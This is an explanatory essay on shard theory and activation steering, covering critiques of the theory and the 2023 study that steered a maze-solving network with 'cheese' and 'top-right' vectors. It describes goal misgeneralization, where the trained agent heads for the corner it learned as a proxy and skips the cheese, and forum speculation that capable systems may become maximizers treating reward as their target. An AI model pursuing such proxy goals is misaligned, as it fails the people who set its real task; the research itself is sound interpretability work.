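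The conclusion is the weak point, because the four steps don't guarantee that a suitable steering vector exists. Steering requires one fixed vector that shifts the governing value in many situations and leaves the rest alone, including the agent's knowledge of where the walls are. Some change to the activations will certainly change what the agent pursues, but it may only be an indirect way of changing the input. For example, in a network whose layers simply follow one another, an experimenter could overwrite a whole layer with activations from another situation, and the remaining layers would produce the output for that situation.

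An agent with a fixed objective could also respond to steering. Its activations hold its beliefs, and if an experimenter lowered its estimate of how much trash lies ahead, it would recharge even though its objective hadn't changed. Schulz's argument gives a reason to expect that steering can change what an agent pursues, but someone who doesn't believe in shards could still expect it to change behaviour.

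### Turner's three conditions

Turner addressed the gap in the same write-up of May 2023. Taking helpfulness as his example, he gave three conditions that he thought sufficient for activation additions to strongly trigger a motivation:

- The network's weights encode circuitry for helpfulness.
- Adding some direction d in activation space engages this circuitry more strongly and does not significantly interfere with the network's other capabilities.
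- The activations for some pair of inputs differ primarily along d.

He thought that d probably exists if the network behaves as shard theory predicts, and that if d exists, a suitable pair probably does too.

Steering can only make a network use circuitry that training has already produced. Turner accepted this limit and did not expect activation additions to fully replace training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers supply the reward. It is also hard to check in advance whether the circuitry exists. A model that produces helpful answers may have circuitry for being helpful, or only for sounding like helpful people in its training text.

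The claim that d exists is a claim about linear representation, which shard theory barely addresses. One reason to expect d is that a computation that switches on in some situations and off in others needs a signal to switch it. If a later layer reads that signal along one direction, pushing the activations in that direction will activate the shard. But the signal may not take this form. For example, a shard might be active when exactly one of two features is present. If the features are written as a pair of zeros and ones, adding (1, 0) to the activations switches the shard on by turning (0, 0) into (1, 0), but switches it off by turning (0, 1) into (1, 1). No fixed vector works for both situations at that layer. A later layer may have combined the two features into a single number, and a fixed vector would work there, which is one reason experimenters have to try several layers.

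Turner's belief that shard theory makes d probable is therefore more of a hunch than a derivation. Shard theory supports the idea that there is something to switch, but it is a further assumption that one direction can switch it. In 2022, word vectors and White's smile vector gave at least as good a reason for that assumption as shard theory did.

Turner thought the main problem was finding the right pair of inputs. This looks easy for a maze agent, because an experimenter can remove the cheese and leave the rest of the maze the same, but nobody can remove only the helpfulness from a sentence. White had the same problem when his smile vector also made faces less masculine. Turner's partial answer was that even a vector for things that merely correlate with helpfulness would be useful, because adding it would show what the network associates with the word.

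None of the three conditions requires reinforcement, so they could hold in a network that never received a reward, such as GPT-2-XL, which learned only by predicting text. Turner extended the idea of the chisel to such training, reasoning that prediction errors also produce updates that reshape a network's computations. That is reasonable, but it stretches the definition of a shard, which refers to reinforcement events.

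For language models, a much shorter argument also points to activations, and it doesn't depend on shards. A prompt that asks a model to be kind changes its behaviour but not its weights, so the effect must pass through the activations. An experimenter could then hope to produce the same effect by changing the activations directly. Anyone who had used a language model in 2022 could have made this argument.

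*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) supports part of it. The researchers compared the values a language model expresses on its own with the values a prompt tells it to express, and computed a direction in the activations for each. For the same value, the two directions have a positive cosine similarity, so they point partly the same way. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vectors have 3,584 entries, and two random vectors of that length would usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero. Real activations are far from random, so some overlap is less surprising than this comparison suggests. But the researchers also found shared neurons that causally affect both forms of expression. The shared directions also reproduce the circle in which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values.

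A model's default values depend partly on activations that a prompt can change. Other neurons are specific to one of the two forms of expression, so a vector made from prompts may miss part of what produces the default values. The results also don't show whether reward produced those values.

### How shards would become a coherent agent

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, has complained that shard theory is not a theory or even a hypothesis. In his view, it restates the default assumption of many machine learning researchers that a network is a set of heuristics. He thinks a better version would explain how simple heuristics combine into subagents, and subagents into an agent that pursues goals consistently. He wrote that shard theorists were so keen to refute the picture of a rational maximizer that they ignored this question. Another critic objected that the theory starts with rules like "if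 a diamond is near, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, with little about what happens in between.

Turner replied that he had once written about the question in some detail, and that he meant interlocking heuristics from which intelligence gradually develops, not just a set of shallow statistical rules. The story of the baby and the juice describes a first step of this kind, from a reflex to a search for juice that is out of sight. But Turner agreed that a substantial gap remains.

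The theory includes one mechanism by which an agent becomes more coherent, which Chan lists among its nine theses as "agentic shards will seize power". A person's concern for health can steer them away from the sweet shop. The sweet-eating shard then never activates, so it is not reinforced and loses influence relative to shards that are. If this goes on long enough, one goal or a small coalition of goals controls behavior in every situation.

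That would undermine shard theory's own argument for steering. If the same goal governs in every situation, the network could encode it entirely in its weights. An experimenter could still change the agent's beliefs through its activations, but Schulz's reason for expecting to change its goals that way would no longer hold. The argument therefore applies best to agents that are still divided, and shard theorists have not said how long agents stay that way.

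The same worry dominates the discussion of systems that reason in text before they act. In the forum thread *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor calls the theory "dangerously incomplete". The contributor thinks it describes current language models fairly well, and animals better than adult humans. But as systems become more intelligent and reflect on their own aims, the contributor expects that by default they will become maximizers or start treating reward as their target. Another participant had made a similar criticism, then noticed that the seizure of power is one of the theory's own theses, and asked whether shard theory is only meant to describe an intermediate stage.

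The thread is evidence of what informed readers doubt, but it contains no experiments to show how such systems behave. The readers do have a concrete reason for doubt, because a system that writes "my aim is to finish the report" reads that sentence again at every later step. The written goal can therefore keep influencing the system as the situation changes, unlike a reflex triggered by the sight of juice. The goal still acts through the activations, so an experimenter could try to steer the system, but the reminder in the text would work against any vector that pushed towards something else.

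*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters while it learns to predict text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a model's apparent values come largely from the people and characters in its training text, and reward mostly selects among them. This differs from shard theory, in which Pope and Turner's baby builds its values from rewarded actions. But someone who held the persona view in 2022 would have had as good a reason to try steering a language model as someone who believed in shards, because Schulz's argument works just as well with characters in place of shards. Which character is speaking depends on the context, so the activations must carry that information.

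### Vagueness, and attempts to define a shard

Chan's main complaint was that nobody could say precisely what a shard is or how to find one in an agent. He also found no specific claims about what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has or how a planner turns bids into an action. The formula for the trash robot is one of many that would fit the theory. Jacy Reese Anthis, who tried to separate the theory into its parts, thought that Pope and Turner could have replaced "shard" with "value" almost throughout and lost very little.

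Turner accepted some of this. He said that calling shard theory a theory may have been a mistake because it did not yet make precise predictions, but that it did make informal ones. For example, he imagined an agent trained on mazes where it starts on the left and the exit is somewhere in the right half. If the exit was also red, the agent might learn to head for red squares when it sees them, to go right when it doesn't, and to do both competently. He did not expect it to search for the exit using a single objective that applies in every situation.

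An agent that looked for maze exits in every new environment would have refuted this prediction. The prediction does less to rule out the view that the agent has one unintended objective, because "get to the right, and get to red things even more" is also a single objective and leads to much the same behaviour. As with the robot and the door, we would have to look inside the network to find out whether it runs two separate computations.

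Other critics thought the true parts of the theory were not new. One reader pointed to research on the lamprey, a primitive fish. Each small region of its pallium, the structure that evolved into our cortex, handles one behaviour, such as fleeing or tracking prey. These regions send bids to another structure, the striatum, which lets the strongest one through. The reader counted this as independent support for shard theory, and it makes bidding more plausible as an account of animal behaviour. It also means that people could arrive at the idea of competing, situation-dependent drives without knowing about shard theory.

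The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected to the human side of the theory. Many human values are strongly heritable, which is hard to explain if genes supply little more than rewards and a learning algorithm. Turner answered a similar objection by pointing out that mathematical ability is also heritable, though evolution can hardly have written mathematics into the genome. Genes may tune how a brain region learns without specifying what it learns. This answers the charge that heritability contradicts the theory, but Pope and Turner still have no account of how such tuning makes one person's values differ from another's. Artificial networks have no genome, so the objection has little bearing on steering.

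The definition has not become much more precise since. In January 2026, the *Shard Theory* reference page on LessWrong, the forum where Pope and Turner published, still described shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations". A researcher cannot use this definition to count the shards in a trained network.

One LessWrong user has sketched a definition of a shard that a program could apply. Each update during reinforcement learning adds a vector to the weights. A sparse autoencoder could be trained on these vectors. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a shared list, and each entry would count as a shard. Reinforcement events would then be "similar" if their updates use the same entry, and the "computation" would be a direction in weight space.

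GPT-2-XL has about 1.5 billion weights, so an autoencoder for vectors that long would be enormous. To make the experiment more practical, the user suggested working with a small part of the network or compressing the autoencoder. Few entries might also be enough, since Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning leaves most of a language model's weights unchanged. But the user only proposed the experiment, and nobody knows whether the resulting entries would correspond to anything like a liking for juice.

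The proposal fits Schulz's division of labour because it places the shard in the weights and its current strength in the activations. A steering vector would then change how active a shard is, not the shard itself. The proposal would also allow a direct test of Turner's claim about d, since a researcher could first identify a shard from the training updates and then look for a direction that activates it.

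In 2022 shard theorists had no such procedure. Chan suggested looking for shards inside small agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as those of Langosco and colleagues. Turner later said he moved to experiments because he had burned out on theoretical writing and felt that readers either misunderstood it or told him they had known it all along. More theory also seemed less important to him when he had not yet confirmed that real networks develop several shards.

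## Early 2023: what the maze-solving network did, and what had been predicted

Turner looked for that confirmation in early 2023 with his trainees Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, in a project for SERI MATS, a mentorship programme for people entering AI safety research. They used one of the maze-solving agents that Langosco and colleagues had already trained to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so they didn't need to train their own.

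### The agent and its training

In the maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward when it reaches a piece of cheese, which can be anywhere in the standard game. Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze. When they later moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the top-right corner. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the experiment to Hubinger, who in 2019 suggested a navigation task in which a location could stand in for the real goal.

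They also trained 15 agents on mazes where the cheese lay at a random spot within the top-right n×n squares, one agent for each n from 1 to 15. Turner's team picked n = 5. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*: the network showed goal misgeneralization, it was large enough to be hard for people to understand, and anyone can look at a maze and see which places the agent is choosing between. The choice affects how far the results generalize, because the agents with n = 1 and n = 2 never went after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 region. A team studying either one would have found little sign of a second goal.

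The network has about 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer computes each activation from a small patch of the layer before it, using the same weights at every position, so information spreads a little further across the image with each layer. At every step, the network receives the whole maze as a 64-by-64-pixel image and returns probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory, so these probabilities depend only on the current image.

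Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. An agent earned 10 points for reaching the cheese, which ended the episode, and received no other reward. The mazes ranged from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and had no loops, so there was only one shortest route between any two squares. By the end of training, the n = 5 agent reached the cheese in almost every maze.

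In the tests the cheese could lie anywhere. Sometimes the mouse went to it, and sometimes it came within three squares of it and carried on to the top-right corner. Watching videos was a slow way to study this, so Mini proposed a map. He ran the network once for every square where the mouse could stand and drew an arrow there with the components

(P(right) - P(left), P(up) - P(down))

If the probabilities are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up and 0.07 for down, the arrow is (0.6, -0.04) and points almost directly right. A single map of these arrows shows what the agent would do anywhere in a maze.

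The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal. But in some mazes the mouse settled far below the corner region, reaching neither the cheese nor the corner. The team first dismissed these mazes as exceptions and only later concluded that the agent's goals were richer than the two they had looked for.

### The predictions and their scores

During the project, each team member wrote down predictions to guard against hindsight bias. Around the beginning of March 2023, when they had finished the first phase but published nothing, they invited others to do the same. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) described the training and asked readers for probabilities. He committed to sharing the results whether or not they confirmed his hunches, and promised to share the team's own answers later.

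About half a dozen readers replied. One had already talked with the team about its results and tried to answer as if he hadn't.

| Prediction | Readers' probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The team will conclude that the agent combines a cheese-seeking and a corner-seeking policy | 60, 60, 65, 70, 85% | It did, and suspected further goals |
| The agent has a single objective that it plans over | 0.5, 10, 10, 10, 80% | The team rejected this |
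| The agent has several contextually activated goals | 15, 20, 40, 60% | The team's conclusion |
| The agent has something weirder than either | 5, 30, 50, 70, 99% | Not the team's conclusion |
| An edit to the activations can cut cheese-getting by 90% and mostly spare corner-reaching | 50, 66, 70% | Probably true |
| Editing 0.01% of the activations can send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes | 1, 10, 15, 15, 35, 40% | Undecided |

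For the fifth row, subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese by 96%, but this measures a single move, not whether the mouse reached the cheese. For the last row, changing one activation out of 32,768 (0.003%) often redirected the mouse, but the team didn't count the mazes the way the question requires.

The first row is a poor test because the outcome is whatever the team decided to conclude. One reader declined to give a number there and wrote "conclude what you want". The three rows about goals have the same weakness, but they do show what people expected. The four readers who put a number on several contextually activated goals gave it 34% on average, about the same as an equal split among the three options. Readers agreed much more that the agent would not have a single objective, which four out of five gave 10% or less. Most of these readers,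 on the forum where shard theory first appeared, were therefore not surprised that the agent had no single goal, but they hadn't settled on the shard theorists' alternative.

Turner's own predictions about behaviour are harder to score, partly because he recalled them later without giving probabilities. He recalled predicting, roughly, that the agent would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes the corner, which was right. He also recalled predicting that it would tend to go to the top-right region and look for cheese once there, because reward had strengthened its cheese-seeking most in that region. This was at best half right, since the agent still reached the cheese about 71% of the time in mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and off the route to the corner.

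Before the project began, he made one much more specific proposal, which was to test whether the mouse is more attracted to cheese that is nearer in a straight line, even when the walking distance is the same.

The probabilities that Turner did publish were about whether steering would work elsewhere. He gave 60% to the claim that adding and subtracting activations could quickly change a language model's values. By his own account, he had already seen the cheese vector work in a few mazes when he first made this estimate, so it doesn't count as a prediction of the maze result. He lowered it to 35% on 4 March, after several other vectors had failed on the maze agent, and raised it to 65% on 9 March, after further results and after learning of related work. Before he tried to redirect the mouse with a single activation, he had a hunch that it would work, but in his excitement he forgot to write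 down a probability.

### What decides between cheese and corner

Many mazes reveal nothing about the agent's priorities, because the cheese lies on the way to the corner. The team therefore studied mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner part. From the videos, the mouse's choice seemed to depend on how close the decision square was to the cheese, how close it was to the corner, and how close the cheese was to the corner. Grietzer measured each of these in several ways, both in steps through the maze and in a straight line, and fitted a logistic regression:

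P(cheese) = 1/(1 + e^-L), where L = b0 + b1 d1 + b2 d2 + ...

The d's are distances, and fitting sets the coefficients b so that the probabilities match what the mouse did. A negative coefficient means a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese.

The team fitted the regression on 8,000 mazes and tested it on another 2,000. Four of the distances were enough to predict the outcome correctly in 83.3% of the test mazes. The mouse got the cheese in 69.1% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been wrong in 30.9%, and the regression cut that error rate by nearly half. No formula could eliminate the errors entirely, because the mouse draws its actions at random from the network's probabilities.

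The largest coefficient, -2.786, is for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right open square. The mouse went four squares out of its way for cheese that lay far along its route, but in another maze it didn't go two squares out of its way for cheese near the start.

The number of steps from the decision square to the cheese has a coefficient of -1.084. A negative effect is expected, because reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards. Cheese d steps away is worth 10γ^d points, with γ slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, cheese is worth 9.0 points at 10 steps and 6.1 points at 50 steps.

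The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese doesn't appear in that expression. If cheese just behind a wall took 30 steps to reach, an agent that cared only about discounted reward would treat it like any other cheese 30 steps away. But the regression gave straight-line distance a coefficient of -0.623, even after controlling for the number of steps to the cheese. Turner had proposed looking for this effect. Under shard theory, cheese that looks close should activate the cheese shard more strongly, and the team presented the result as a success for reasoning from the theory.

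The fourth coefficient, for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region where the cheese had been in training, had the opposite sign from what the team had expected. They had reasoned that a choice far from the region resembles the rewarded training situations less, so cheese-seeking should be weaker there. But the coefficient was +1.326, meaning that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when it was far from the region, and the team wrote that they were confused.

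The team presumably rescaled the distances before fitting, because the coefficients can't be effects per square. At -2.786 per square, moving the cheese two squares could lower the probability from 94% to 6%, but the agent's behaviour changed much more gradually. The team later warned readers not to rely on the sizes of the coefficients.

### The corrected analysis

A reader, Dan Braun, pointed out that the distances are correlated with one another, which can make even the sign of a coefficient misleading. If two distances always rose and fell together, coefficients of -2.8 and +1.3 would give the same predictions as -1.5 and 0, so the data couldn't determine which pair was correct.

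Grietzer redid the analysis with Turner's help. The agent ran through 10,000 new mazes, of which 5,239 were usable, and this time always guessing "cheese" was right in 71.4% of them. He first tried each of 11 distances on its own, and six beat 71.4%. He then fitted those six together on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept the three whose coefficients never changed sign. These three alone predicted 82.4% of outcomes correctly.

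| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient among the final three | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | -1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 75.4% | -0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | -0.516 | 81.7% |
| Decision square to 5×5 region, straight line | 70.8% | Left out | |

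The last row shows that the distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, used on its own, predicts slightly worse than always guessing "cheese". Including it had raised the accuracy of the first regression, but almost any fourth distance does so, often with a flipped sign, and the gains don't add up when several are included. Grietzer and Turner concluded that the puzzling +1.326 coefficient was a statistical artifact. Their original prediction still failed, because they had expected a clear effect in the other direction and the corrected analysis found no reliable effect.

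The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is well supported, because accuracy falls from 82.4% to 75.9% without it. Removing the number of steps to the cheese lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, but an experiment also supports that factor. When the researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to turn towards the cheese.

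The evidence for the straight-line distance to the cheese is weak. (The follow-up lists the factors in two different orders, but the weak one is the same in both.) It has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, so either of the two predicts R² = 0.886² = 78.5% of the variation in the other. Statisticians measure the damage with the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1/(1 - R²) = 1/(1 - 0.785) ≈ 4.7

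which is above the usual warning level of 4. It means that the coefficient's margin of error is about 2.2 times as wide (the square root of 4.7) as it would be if the two distances were unrelated. Removing the straight-line distance cost 0.7 percentage points in one batch of mazes and nothing at all in a second batch of 10,000. The team also tried to edit mazes so that only this distance changed, but such edits are hard to make, and the results were mixed. Turner said that he should not have made the effect a headline result.

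Mini and colleagues also ran the three-distance regression on the 13 agents from n = 3 to n = 15 trained by Langosco and colleagues, using about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the number of steps and the cheese's distance from the corner were negative in all 13. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine agents (though very close to zero in two of them), exactly zero in three and positive in one. In the body of their paper, they nevertheless state that visual closeness to the cheese activates the agent's pursuit of it. They are more cautious only in the appendix, which fits these results better. Straight-line distance may well have an effect in the n = 5 agent, but if so it is small, and training doesn't produce it reliably.

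### Predictions that did not need shard theory

Even a strong straight-line effect could have been predicted without shard theory. The reader who had talked with the team also guessed that straight-line distance would matter and distance through the maze would not. He reasoned that a convolutional network applies the same weights everywhere, so "go to the cheese when it is nearby" is an easy rule for it to learn, and "nearby" most naturally means nearby in the picture. The details of the network support his argument. Halfway through it, each channel (one of 128 grids of activations at that layer) has 256 positions, and the pixels of a piece of cheese can affect only 25 to 100 of them, depending on where the cheese is. Their influence spreads across the picture regardless of the walls. But his guess was too strong, because the number of steps through the maze clearly matters too. He also expected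 attraction to stop sharply about five squares from the cheese, but the team found that it declined fairly smoothly.

Another reader gave a probability for every distance. He expected the network to have learned "go up and to the right" as a rule of thumb, and his numbers hold up well:

| The mouse is likelier to take the cheese when... | Reader's probability | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|
| the cheese is close to the top-right square in a straight line | 90% | Strong support |
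| the decision square is close to the cheese in steps | 73% | Strong support |
| the decision square is close to the cheese in a straight line | 70% | Weak support |
| the decision square is close to the 5×5 region in a straight line | 40% | No support |

He was right to be doubtful about the last row, where the team's reasoning from shard theory had gone wrong. He did less well on the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square, which he gave 92%. Its coefficient changed sign once the regression included the other distances. His answers show that someone could predict the strongest effect in the data from the training set-up. The cheese had always been near the corner during training, so an observer with no theory of values might expect the agent to be better at finding it there. But one reader's answers can't show that a simple rule of thumb beats shard theory, and he evidently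 knew the theory, because elsewhere he compared part of the network to a shard.

Shard theory's most central prediction was that the agent would switch between goals depending on the situation. It did, and one reader had put 80% on the opposite view, that the agent would plan for a single objective. But several others predicted much the same behavior from ordinary reasoning about training. One of them expected the network to learn a way to find nearby cheese, along with heuristics such as going to the top-right corner first, with distance determining which it used.

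One reader asked whether the team had also written down what it would expect if its assumptions were false. The questionnaire had no place to record those expectations, and without such a record a failed prediction is easy to explain away.

### Would a better-trained agent simply seek the cheese?

In the discussion of the statistics, one commenter objected that the network was too weak to support conclusions about smarter agents. He asked whether a larger network with a different architecture and enough training could learn an explicit path-finding algorithm. He wasn't sure, but he thought such a network would be better at getting the cheese, possibly after a sudden jump in performance. He predicted that as agents become more capable, modelling them as choosing actions to achieve one goal will predict their behaviour better than shard theory does, and that this will happen at or below human-level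 ability.

Turner replied that the network was good at its task. It reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, and a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to do so, which suggested that the larger one had more capacity than it needed. Fresh copies of the network that Mini had trained behaved similarly. Turner thought this kind of network was very unlikely to perform an explicit search, because search is awkward to build out of convolutional layers. But he thought that an agent could choose its actions by their predicted consequences and still have shards, so greater skill at planning would not by itself favour the rival view.

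His point about training is good. When an agent already earns the full reward in every training maze, more of the same training changes it very little. A rule such as "go to the corner, then look around" earns nearly as much there as a search for cheese, so reward does little to favor the search. A different kind of network might still learn the general rule of searching for cheese, because network designs differ in what they learn most easily.

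The commenter proposed testing DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning system that also learns a model of its surroundings. He would have bet at even odds that it would reach the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and he gave a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by more than 90% and very surprised by more than 99%. Neither reported any test results in the exchange.

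The commenter's other argument, about the training mazes, was stronger. He suggested keeping 25 possible cheese positions but scattering them over the whole maze, and predicted that the resulting agent would nearly always find the cheese. Turner agreed there was a good chance that this would produce something closer to an agent that seeks cheese everywhere. The commenter also guessed that the n = 15 agent would reach the cheese in more than 95% of test mazes. Turner replied "Nice prediction!" and shared a chart from Langosco and colleagues, but added that he had found a few videos in which even this agent missed the cheese.

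Langosco and colleagues had found the same pattern. As the region in which the cheese can lie grows, the agent becomes more likely to generalise correctly, but it keeps using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region is quite large. For this reason, the commenter called the n = 5 agent's behaviour fragile and artificial. The behaviour does depend on training in mazes where the cheese is in or near the corner. The agent is therefore a poor guide to what training on varied mazes produces, but it is useful for studying what an agent learns when its training doesn't distinguish between two goals.

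## Early 2023: steering the maze-solving network

Statistics on the mouse's choices could show when it went for the cheese, but not which computations made it do so. To identify those computations, Turner's team changed the network's activations by hand and compared the maps of arrows before and after. Their first edit, subtracting a steering vector, worked. They had the vector by January 2023 and published it in March.

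### The cheese vector

The procedure has four steps:

1. Put the mouse on its starting square in the bottom-left corner of a maze, and make two images of the maze, one with the cheese and one without.
2. Run the network on both images and record the activations at one layer about halfway through. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid, which makes 32,768 activations.
3. Subtract the record without cheese from the record with cheese. The difference is the cheese vector.
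4. Let the mouse walk through the maze with the cheese in it. At every step, subtract the cheese vector at the same layer before the remaining layers run.

The team chose the layer by trying the subtraction at every available layer and keeping the one where the effect looked most interesting.

Let A(c, s) stand for the layer's activations when the cheese is present and the mouse is on square s, and A(0, s) for the activations without cheese. The cheese vector v and the edited activations A'(s) are then

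v = A(c, start) - A(0, start)

A'(s) = A(c, s) - v

This is the ActAdd formula with a coefficient of -1. Mini and colleagues also tried other coefficients, but they made no appreciable difference.

At the starting square the result is trivial, because subtracting v from A(c, start) gives A(0, start), which is what the network computes when there is no cheese. The team argued that the edit as a whole isn't trivial, because they compute v at the starting square and then use it wherever the mouse goes. To see what difference this makes, let d(s) = A(c, s) - A(0, s) be the effect of the cheese on the activations when the mouse is on square s. Then

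A'(s) = A(0, s) + [d(s) - d(start)]

and the bracket is whatever the subtraction gets wrong. As a made-up example, suppose the cheese raises one activation by 0.6 when the mouse is at the start, but by 0.9 when the mouse is right next to the cheese. Subtracting 0.6 then leaves a third of the cheese's effect in place.

The bracket can be nonzero only in activations that depend on both the cheese and the mouse. At this layer, a pixel affects only a block of each grid, from 5×5 positions for a pixel in the corner of the picture to 10×10 for one in the middle. If the cheese's block overlaps neither the mouse's block nor the starting square's, the bracket is exactly zero. In a full-size maze of 25×25 squares, the blocks for the mouse and the cheese don't overlap if the two are at least about 16 squares apart horizontally or vertically. So the team's answer is right for many squares, but for the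 others the subtraction is mathematically the same as removing the cheese.

The bracket may be small even near the cheese. Another researcher later ran the same network on mazes without inner walls and measured how much the cheese changed the activations at each layer. In the first half of the network, which includes the cheese vector's layer, the size of this change hardly depended on how far the mouse was from the cheese. It began to depend on distance only a few layers later.

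### What subtracting it did

The team tested subtracting the cheese vector at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The median probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of turning towards the corner rose substantially, while other actions, such as standing still or going back, stayed about as likely. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of turning towards the cheese in only one maze, by 0.005.

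To check whether any disturbance halfway through the network could cause a large drop in cheese-seeking, the team added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. The arrows became short and pointed in all directions, so the mouse no longer headed anywhere in particular. With the cheese vector, the mouse still navigated the maze competently, but went to a different place.

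At first the team thought they were reducing a general motivation to seek cheese, but two further tests counted against this. If they were, adding the vector should have made the mouse seek the cheese more, but it had almost no effect. There was room for an increase, since the mouse misses the cheese in about 30% of mazes with a decision square. A general motivation should also be the same in every maze, but when the team took the vector from maze 0 and subtracted it in maze 3, the mouse behaved as usual.

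Grietzer suggested that the vector affects the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the picture. Subtracting the vector would signal that nothing is there, while adding it would signal strongly that cheese is there. A network that has already detected the cheese has no use for the added signal, which would explain why adding the vector did so little.

The local blindness hypothesis makes two predictions that the idea of a general motivation doesn't. The first is that a cheese vector should work in any other maze where the cheese is in the same place. Mazes 0 and 795 have different walls and colours but the same cheese position, and the vector from maze 0 made the mouse ignore the cheese in maze 795. Vectors often transferred when the cheese was up to two squares away in either direction, but generally not further.

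The second prediction is that subtracting the vector should have the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze. In mazes 0 and 12 the two maps of arrows were practically identical, but in maze 7 they differed. Mini and colleagues concluded that hiding the cheese is a good approximation to the vector's effect but doesn't fully account for it. They didn't count how often the two conditions match, so nobody knows how good the approximation is. The formula above suggests looking for mismatches at squares close to the cheese and in mazes where the cheese is close to the start.

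These tests therefore suggest that subtracting the cheese vector mostly removed the information that the maze contained cheese, rather than making the mouse care less about it. Painting over the cheese in the image would have had much the same effect, although it was far from obvious in advance that a single subtraction halfway through the network would remove the information so cleanly.

Turner later tested whether the result held for other networks. Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 agents, and he had deliberately avoided looking at results for the remaining 14. Before running the test, he put an 80% probability on the method visibly working on at least seven of them. It worked on 13, though one of these, the agent trained with cheese in the top-right 2×2 squares, goes for cheese so rarely that the result is ambiguous. The method failed on the agent trained with cheese always in the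 corner square, which never goes out of its way for cheese and so had no cheese-seeking to reduce. Turner judged success by looking at the maps, without a numerical test. Adding the cheese vector did increase cheese-seeking in maze 0 for the agent trained on the 6×6 region, so the lack of any effect from adding it does not hold for every agent.

### The top-right vector

In January, Turner had also looked for vectors for things other than cheese but found none. A few weeks later, a sceptical teammate told him that if the method was as good as he thought, they should have found more than one vector in the maze environment. Turner agreed, and decided to become much more pessimistic about the method if he couldn't find a second one within a day.

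Turner started from Grietzer's observation that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the highest square it can reach there is closer to the extreme corner. He took a maze, opened a corridor to that corner, and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. In both mazes, the mouse was on the starting square and the cheese was in the same place. He had thought about the idea for five minutes and gave it a 30% chance of working at the first attempt, which it did.

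In maze 0, the unedited mouse settles far below the top-right corner. Adding the top-right vector at every step sends it all the way up. Half the vector has only a slight effect. Five times the vector still sends the mouse up the right-hand column, as the original vector does, but 20 times the vector makes it tend to go down and left almost everywhere. In small mazes, the vector often has no effect. Mini and colleagues ran the same kind of test at 100 decision squares and found that adding the vector clearly raised the probability of turning towards the corner.

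The top-right vector worked only when it was added, unlike the cheese vector, which worked only when it was subtracted. Subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse avoid the corner, and adding the cheese vector did not make it seek cheese. Turner wrote that he didn't know why. He was also puzzled that either vector worked, since he had expected such changes to push the activations outside their usual range and break the computations in the later layers.

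The limited reach of each pixel partly explains this. The two mazes differ only near the corner, so the top-right vector is zero except in the part of each grid that those few squares can affect. While the mouse is far from there, adding the vector to the original maze's activations gives exactly the activations for the maze with the corridor. The later layers can process these normally because a real maze could have produced them. Subtracting the cheese vector similarly gives the activations for a maze without cheese. Subtracting the top-right vector or adding the cheese vector produces activations that no maze would, such as those for cheese twice on the same square. This explains why each vector works in one direction, but not why the opposite direction has so little effect when it could just as well have disrupted the mouse's behavior.

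Mini and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which the network tracks how much priority to give the corner and the vector raises that priority. The two interpretations are compatible, since a visible corridor to the corner may be what raises the priority, but they predict different results when a vector from one maze is applied in another.

A vector from one maze works to some extent in others. The one from maze 0 sent the mouse to the top-right corner in maze 2, and in maze 28 it made the mouse go up and then right without quite reaching the corner. A vector from maze 1, which is only 3×3 squares, sent the mouse to the middle of the much larger maze 60. The game surrounds a small maze with walls to fill the 25×25 grid, so the top-right corner of maze 1 is near the middle of the picture. The vector seems to have drawn the mouse to that place in the picture. If it had simply raised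 the priority of the corner, the mouse should have gone to the corner of maze 60.

Turner also used both vectors at once, adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner, so the effects combined. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the vectors didn't interfere, though they claim only that combining them sometimes works. Interference is less likely when the cheese is far from the corner, because the two vectors then change different parts of the grids.

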